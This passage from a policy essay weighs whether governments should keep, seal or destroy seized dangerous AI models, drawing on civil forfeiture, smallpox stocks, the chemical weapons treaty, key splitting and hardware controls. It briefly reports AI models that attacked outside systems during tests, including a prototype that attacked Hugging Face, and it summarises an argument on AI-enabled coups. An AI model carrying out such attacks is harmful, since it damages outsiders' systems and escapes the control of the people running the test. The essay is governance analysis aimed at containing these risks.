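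Early access of this kind makes a seized model less valuable to the American government, at least if the model is no better than what American companies provide. A foreign state's secret model would still be valuable, because it could reveal how a rival attacks. Seizure also removes a restraint on the government, because a confiscated model has no supplier who can refuse a use it objects to. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

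### Whether officials would seize more

If an agency may use what it confiscates, it has a reason to confiscate more. Civil forfeiture provides the best evidence of how strongly officials respond to such an incentive. It lets American police take cash, cars or houses that they link to a crime, often without the owner being convicted. In most states, police and prosecutors can keep most or all of the proceeds. Lawmakers intended this partly to encourage them to pursue drug dealers.

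Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson (2007) found in *Finders Keepers* that counties cut police funding when seizures rose, which cancelled part of the reward, and that police responded to what they gained after those cuts. Jefferson Holcomb, Tomislav Kovandzic and Marian Williams (2011) studied a federal programme that returns much of the forfeited money to local police who bring cases to federal agencies. Police in states with less generous forfeiture laws received more from it, which suggests that some went around their own state's rules. Brian Kelly and Maureen Kole (2016), however, found that forfeiture income had only a small effect on how agencies policed.

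The evidence supports a modest worry about AI. Police can seize small sums from thousands of people, many of whom can't afford to fight for them, whereas there will be few frontier models to seize and their owners will have excellent lawyers. An agency that wanted a model would be more likely to let this influence borderline decisions. It might judge a model dangerous on weak evidence, take the files when an order to shut the model down would have been enough, or find another reason to postpone erasing them. Foreign owners would have less protection, since they may be unable to sue and a government will seldom admit that it has their model.

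In 2015 New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture, and it now sends the proceeds of criminal forfeiture to the state's general fund. This remedy would transfer well to AI, where the equivalent would be to bar an agency from running any model it seizes.

### Whether a government could escape its checks

More alarmingly, officials could use a kept model against their own political system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, and that advanced AI could replace many of those people. One danger they identify is exclusive access, in which a few officials have much stronger AI than the courts, legislators and journalists who are supposed to restrain them.

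The argument is strongest for systems that could do the work of a large part of a government, and weaker for one confiscated model in an isolated laboratory. Replacing thousands of officials would take a great many chips, and data centres of that size are hard to hide from a legislature that approves their budget. The danger would grow if the seized model were far more capable than any other, or if officials used it to build successors.

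Spying on opponents is a more likely abuse, since it needs only one copy of a capable model and a handful of loyal staff. Governments that bought the spyware Pegasus, which its maker sells for fighting crime and terrorism, have repeatedly used it against critics. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phone of the Polish opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. Poland's ruling party later acknowledged that the state had bought the spyware but denied using it against the opposition. A government might use a seized hacking model for similar spying without relying on an outside vendor that could cut off the service or keep records.

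Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could be misused for authoritarian ends, because it centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might hold power over it with little public oversight. They suggest limiting the risk from governments through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. This is a reasonable defence of a ban on training, but a weaker defence of keeping a forbidden model, because destroying the model would also stop the company from using it and would not give it to anybody else.

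### Whether destruction would be fairer

Destroying a seized model removes the advantages its custodian gets from keeping it, but does not necessarily make countries more equal. Destroying the remaining smallpox stocks would have left every honest government in the same position, because countries other than the custodians had already given up their virus. But a state that already has comparable AI models loses little by erasing a seized one.

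Computing power is distributed very unevenly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud facilities with the graphics processors that AI uses. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models that exceed the limit they propose. They counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. The companies that own the strongest of these are mostly American and Chinese.

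Suppose a small country finds a great power's secret hacking model on smuggled servers. If the small country erases the model, the great power still has the original, and the small country has lost its best chance of learning how to defend itself. A rule that always required destruction would therefore favour the great power. If the United States seized the same model, it could probably learn much of what it needed from its own companies' models, so it would lose less by destroying the model, and doing so would reassure other countries more. Fairness between states is therefore a good reason to destroy a model only when keeping it would give a state an ability that others lack.

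A custodian could also promise to keep the model only for defence. People who defend the smallpox stocks deny that America keeps the virus as a military deterrent. They point out that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and that the Biological Weapons Convention permits protective research. But the Soviet Union accepted the same limit under the convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly broke it. Such a promise is more credible within a state, where a court or a parliamentary committee can demand records and punish an official who lies. Even there, somebody outside the agency must be able to compare what the model did with what it was supposed to do. Between states, a promise not to use a model would be nearly impossible to check unless foreign inspectors could watch every run.

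Sharing custody weakens any one state's control over the model but can make a leak more likely. Tucker describes this dilemma for smallpox. A country that had given up its virus might ask to send scientists to work with it, and each additional person with access would increase the risk of an accident or theft. For an AI model, giving every partner a copy would be the worst way to share. If each site had a 1% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of a leak over three years would rise from about 3% with one site to about 14% with five. The partners could instead keep one copy that nobody can run without permission from several of them. This adds no new sites, but it gives more people a reason to ask for access and lets any partner obstruct urgent research.

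The critics of 2011 mostly asked for a share of the results, which is safer to grant than shared possession. A custodian can pass on fixes for software flaws, ways to detect an attack and explanations of how a model went wrong without giving anyone the weights. It would still learn everything first, and other countries would have to trust that it was not holding back the most useful findings. They could rely less on trust if their own experts chose some of the tests and received the results at the same time as the custodian.

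## Rules for keeping, sealing and destroying, tested on four cases

A custodian can promise to protect a seized model, use it only for defence and share what it learns. Outsiders can hold it to those promises only if they become rules that outsiders can check. Two weapons treaties offer a starting point, because each bans a class of dangerous materials but lets states keep some for protective work.

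### What the weapons treaties allow

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its members may never keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty text, available from the non-profit NTI, gave them nine months to destroy such material or divert it to peaceful purposes.

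Under a similar rule for AI, a state that seized a dangerous model would have a short deadline to either destroy it or put it to a stated peaceful use. Governments could easily agree on such a rule, since it needs no numbers or inspectors. But each state would judge its own purposes, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly made smallpox weapons.

Even a government acting in good faith may not know what dangerous material it still holds. In 1975 a US Senate committee learned that a CIA laboratory still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, five years after President Nixon had ordered the government to destroy such stocks. The agency's former director testified that he had told staff to get rid of it.

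The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is far more exact. Its strictest rules cover the chemicals on its Schedule 1, which include nerve agents and mustard gas. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state that wants these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes must:

- hold no more than one tonne of them in total;
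- make them at a single small facility, with limited exceptions, such as one other site that may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes;
- describe a new small-scale facility to the treaty's secretariat at least 180 days before it opens;
- declare each year what its facilities made, used and stored, and what they expect to make next year;
- accept inspectors and monitoring instruments on site.

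A state may draw part of its one-tonne allowance from its old chemical weapons, which are the closest equivalent to a confiscated model. By July 2023, the eight states that had declared chemical weapons had disposed of about 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category. They withdrew only 2.913 tonnes of that for permitted uses, or about one part in 24,000, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the organisation that enforces the treaty.

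The paperwork is manageable. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain reported on its chemical defence programme in April 2025 and declared its Schedule 1 plans for 2026 that August. Twenty-four states had a total of 28 Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year and spent an average of about 21 inspector-days on each.

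Syria shows the limits of this system. Inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed the chemical weapons it declared, but it amended its declaration 20 times, adding four research and development facilities and activities involving six more chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still unresolved. OPCW (2026) repeats that the original declaration was neither accurate nor complete. The custodian of an AI model could likewise pass every inspection of its declared laboratory while running another copy elsewhere, and a drive holding a model is much easier to hide than a chemical plant.

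### What could replace a limit on quantity

A limit on quantity works for nerve agents because a smaller stock can kill fewer people and tests use it up. Inspectors can add what a facility made and received to its stock at the start of the year, subtract what it used and shipped, and compare the result with what is there. This doesn't work for a model file, because half a model is useless, running a whole one doesn't use it up, and copying it leaves nothing missing for inspectors to find.

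One replacement would be a limit on copies, such as one encrypted working copy and one backup. This reduces the places the model could leak from, but inspectors cannot confirm that a state is obeying the limit, for the same reason they cannot confirm that it has erased every copy.

Special hardware could make copies countable again, but it suits a company protecting a product better than a government storing a dangerous model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that have a single model built permanently into the silicon. Inspectors could count these chips like vials. But the custodian would first have to send the weights to a chip factory, which creates another chance of a leak. The chips also generate about 17,000 fragments of text per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as ordinary graphics processors, so a thief who took one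 would have a fast model ready to use.

Limits on running time are easier to check because running a model takes chips, which inspectors can count. The chemical treaty similarly limits the size of a small-scale facility's reaction vessels. Each may hold no more than 100 litres, and those larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. This limits how fast the facility could make a weapon.

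A custodian could agree to a limit of, say, eight chips in an isolated room for 90 days. That is 8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 chip-hours, enough for many tests but of little use to an agency that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once. However, a low limit could stop an investigation halfway. AISI needed 225 trials to replay one attack by Claude Mythos 5, and it could not have known that number when the attack happened.

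A cap on chip-hours limits how much a custodian can do with a model but not which experiments the custodian can run, so someone also has to approve them. An approval could name the question, the tools, the number of runs and the results that may leave the room. Anything else would be a violation, even if it took only a minute.

### Where to keep the model

A national laboratory is the quickest custodian to set up, because the state that seized the model already has legal authority over it and can hire staff with security clearance. But the state would be judging its own conduct, and it could gain all three of a custodian's advantages: use, knowledge and control over access.

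An international repository would be fairer, but none exists. States would have to agree on a host country and on a staff drawn from many governments. The host could later seize the building, and the mixed staff would make it harder to keep out spies. The model would also have to be sent there, and nobody could prove that the sender had not kept a copy.

The chemical treaty takes a middle course, with national facilities and foreign inspectors, and this is probably the best arrangement for most seized models. But its transfer rules need to be stricter for AI. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals to another member if both give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on. Sending a model abroad would create another copy, so it would be safer for foreign scientists to study the model where it is held.

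### Splitting the key

Encryption lets a custodian store a model so that having the files is not enough to open them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a working prototype of an encrypted file format for model weights that is meant to do this. It assumes that a trusted service manages the keys and does not cover how to protect that service. For a seized model, choosing whom to trust with the keys is harder than encrypting the files.

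The custodian could divide the key among five parties, such as the laboratory, a court, a parliamentary auditor and two foreign bodies, so that any three together can open the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two do not.

Suppose the key is the number 7. (A real one might have nearly 80 digits.) A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to define a curve:

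y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five parties each receive one of the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three can together work out the curve's height at x = 0, which is the key. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two parties can't do this, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at x = 0. Real systems replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime, so that two parties' numbers reveal nothing about the key.

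Splitting the key makes theft much harder. If each party had a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief while the model was in storage, and the thefts were independent, a thief would have about a 0.12% chance of getting at least three shares. The arrangement also tolerates some failures. If each party had a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help when needed, a three-of-five key would be unusable about 0.9% of the time, compared with 41% for a key that required all five shares.

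*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) includes code for the stricter kind, in which several sites analyse data together and every site must help decrypt the result. Each site makes its own part of the key, so the whole key never exists in one place. This would be useful for a seized model, because in the simpler scheme whoever creates the key could secretly keep it.

The number of shares needed to open the model also determines how many parties it takes to destroy it. With a three-of-five key, the files become permanently unreadable only after three parties erase their shares. With a four-of-five key, any two parties could destroy the model. A state worried about endless retention should therefore prefer four of five, while one worried about losing evidence should prefer three of five.

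### Hardware that could enforce the rules

A split key no longer protects the model once the parties have decrypted it, because the people running it might copy the weights. Special hardware could reduce this danger, but much of it does not exist yet.

Cloud providers and chipmakers already sell confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Scher and Thiergart explain that two countries could use it to test a model with only the code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. They warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

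*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no operating system for an attacker to exploit. Users could only send questions and receive answers. Engineers would still have to limit how much the answers revealed about the weights, perhaps by adding noise or withholding the model's written reasoning. The device would suit tests of what a model can do but would hinder researchers who need to read that reasoning or examine the network's internal activity.

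Other designs would destroy or disable a stolen copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses enclosures that detect a break-in and erase the weights and keys. Adapting these enclosures to AI chips could take substantial work, partly because the chips produce a great deal of heat, which has to escape without weakening the enclosure. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes tying a model to one chip's unique physical properties so that it would not run correctly on any other chip. In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave models that run only on specific hardware its lowest readiness rating, meaning they lacked even functional prototypes.

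The most ambitious proposal would have chips automatically enforce rules agreed by several countries. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure processor that controls an AI chip, accepts new rules only if enough of the designated parties approve them, and can stop the chip unless it regularly receives a new licence. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), reports that the researchers began with this vision of international enforcement but concluded while writing the paper that key parts of it were probably infeasible, both technically and politically, at least in early versions.

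In principle, a custodian could avoid decrypting the weights by using homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this or hardware locking is practical, and identifies scale as a key challenge.

A state that seized a model this month would therefore have to rely mainly on an isolated room, a split key and trustworthy people. It could also use confidential computing, but should not assume this would stop a hostile government.

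### Rules for the people who run it

Someone independent of the laboratory should approve its experiments, but reviewing every small change separately would stall the work. Under the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval before a monitored training run begins, but the treaty's technical body approves a set of small changes in advance. Reviewers of a seized model could adopt a similar compromise by approving a family of tests, so that researchers could reword their questions without asking again.

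A ban on further training would stop the custodian from improving the model. It would also block some useful research, since investigators may need to fine-tune a model to learn what a thief could train it to do. The rule could allow fine-tuning in an approved experiment if the laboratory erased the resulting model afterwards. Hardware that can run models but not train them efficiently would help to enforce the ban, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* described such hardware as still needing significant work.

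A custodian's compliance with a ban on operational use is hard to check. Isolating the laboratory from outside networks helps, but a researcher can still leave with knowledge of a software flaw that the model found. The laboratory should therefore log every flaw, report it to the software's owner by a fixed deadline, and let an auditor compare the log with the reports. An agency that conducts cyberattacks should not run the laboratory.

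Custodians should publish their findings by default, after giving software owners time to fix their software. Outsiders also need a way to check the findings. When Ukraine asked for help in 2024 after an incident that reportedly involved a toxic chemical, the chemical weapons inspectors had two laboratories analyse the samples separately. A custodian could similarly have a second team, chosen by someone else, repeat the most important tests. The custodian would then not be the only source of evidence on whether it should keep the model.

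Inspectors need to know that nobody has run a sealed copy. Numbered seals and cameras can show that a drive stayed in its safe, but it is harder to show that nobody has used the key. As *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, anyone can produce a signature to prove that a party signed an approval, but proving that the party signed nothing would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

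A three-of-five split makes this easier. If three parties can show that they never released their shares, the other two could not have opened the file. But these checks cannot rule out copies made before encryption, so officials should encrypt the model as soon as they seize it, in front of witnesses.

### An expiry date

The smallpox stocks survived one deadline after another partly because destroying them required a new agreement. A rule for AI models could instead require the custodian to destroy the model on a fixed date unless a named body voted to renew permission to keep it.

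American surveillance law shows that expiry dates sometimes work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress attached end dates to several new powers, which it then renewed repeatedly. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and three of the powers lapsed without Congress having to repeal them.

Proposals for AI governance use the same idea. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers making updates to chip rules expire after a limited time, which would be extended if the parties disagree.

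Automatic destruction gives up some of the value of keeping a model for possible later use, and it gives power to anyone who benefits from deadlock. If renewal required a rival government's consent, that government could force the destruction of a model that revealed the government's hacking methods, so no single foreign party should have a veto. The custodian might also lose a useful model through neglect, for example if an election left the renewal body without members. A warning several months before the deadline and a short grace period after it would reduce this risk.

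The body that sets a destruction date can always change it, as the World Health Assembly did for the smallpox virus stocks. But the holders of a split key could have standing orders to erase their shares on that date. If reading the model took four of five shares, any two holders who obeyed would make it unreadable, so officials who wanted to keep it would have to act openly before the date.

Each renewal should require the custodian to name the next experiment, explain why a substitute would not work, and estimate the risk of a leak over the whole period of storage, including the years already past. A term of six to twelve months seems sensible for a hacking model, since openly available models soon match the leading ones in hacking ability.

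### Decisions for the four kinds of system

No government is known to have applied rules like these to a seized model, so the decisions below are inferences from typical facts about each kind of system.

| Question | Illegal image generator | Frontier model trained in breach of a limit | Model that attacked outsiders in a test | Foreign state's hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do other copies exist? | Very likely | Possibly, at the company | Yes, if officials took only a copy | Almost certainly |
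| Is there unique research value? | Rarely | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes, about the incident | Yes, for defence |
| How harmful would a leak be? | Serious, and the danger does not fade | Potentially catastrophic | Serious, but probably less so each year | Serious, above all if criminals got it |
| Can outsiders check the custodian? | Yes, through the courts | Yes, through courts and auditors | Yes, if the company cooperates | Only with difficulty |
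| Are legal proceedings open? | Yes | Yes, perhaps for years | Possibly | Perhaps against the smugglers |

Police should seal the image generator as evidence and destroy it after the last appeal. Keeping it longer would serve no purpose, although erasing it will not end the danger because other offenders probably have copies. Police can keep a digital fingerprint and a small sample of the weights to recognise those copies. If the generator used a new method that defeated the tools for detecting abuse images, authorised testers should study it for a few months before police erase it.

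A court should have the unreleased frontier model sealed until the case ends, with the key split among the court, the company and independent parties. The company might still win the model back, and in the meantime nobody should run it except for tests the court orders as evidence. If the company loses, the state should destroy the model within a few months unless reviewers approve a particular experiment.

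Poor security would reverse this decision. If independent testers broke into the storage site and put the risk of a leak at 10% a year, the chance of a leak over three years of litigation would be 27%. The court should then let experts for both sides test the model immediately and order its destruction, even if the state might later have to pay compensation.

When a model has attacked outsiders during a test, the government should normally leave its files with the company and send investigators there. OpenAI has already encrypted the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face, and moving it would add risk without helping anyone learn more. Investigators should start by studying released models, because one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has behaved similarly in simulated exercises. They should unseal the prototype only for questions they can't answer from the logs and released models, and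 with a deadline for finishing the work and erasing the prototype. If the company withheld logs, altered evidence or secretly kept using the prototype, the government should seize it and have a public laboratory study it.

The foreign hacking model is the strongest candidate for immediate study, because its makers can still use their own copy. A civilian cyber-defence agency should test it in an isolated laboratory for up to six months, report the flaws it finds to software owners, and destroy the model. Prosecutors in a smuggling case would rarely need the model, since the hardware and shipping records would usually be enough evidence. A country without a secure laboratory should keep the model sealed until it can bring in foreign experts and equipment.

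The case for study would mostly disappear if reliable intelligence showed that the foreign state had erased the model and all its backups. Defenders would no longer face the model, and the seized copy might be the last one. The custodian should then destroy that copy, unless the model had failed in some way that researchers had never seen elsewhere.
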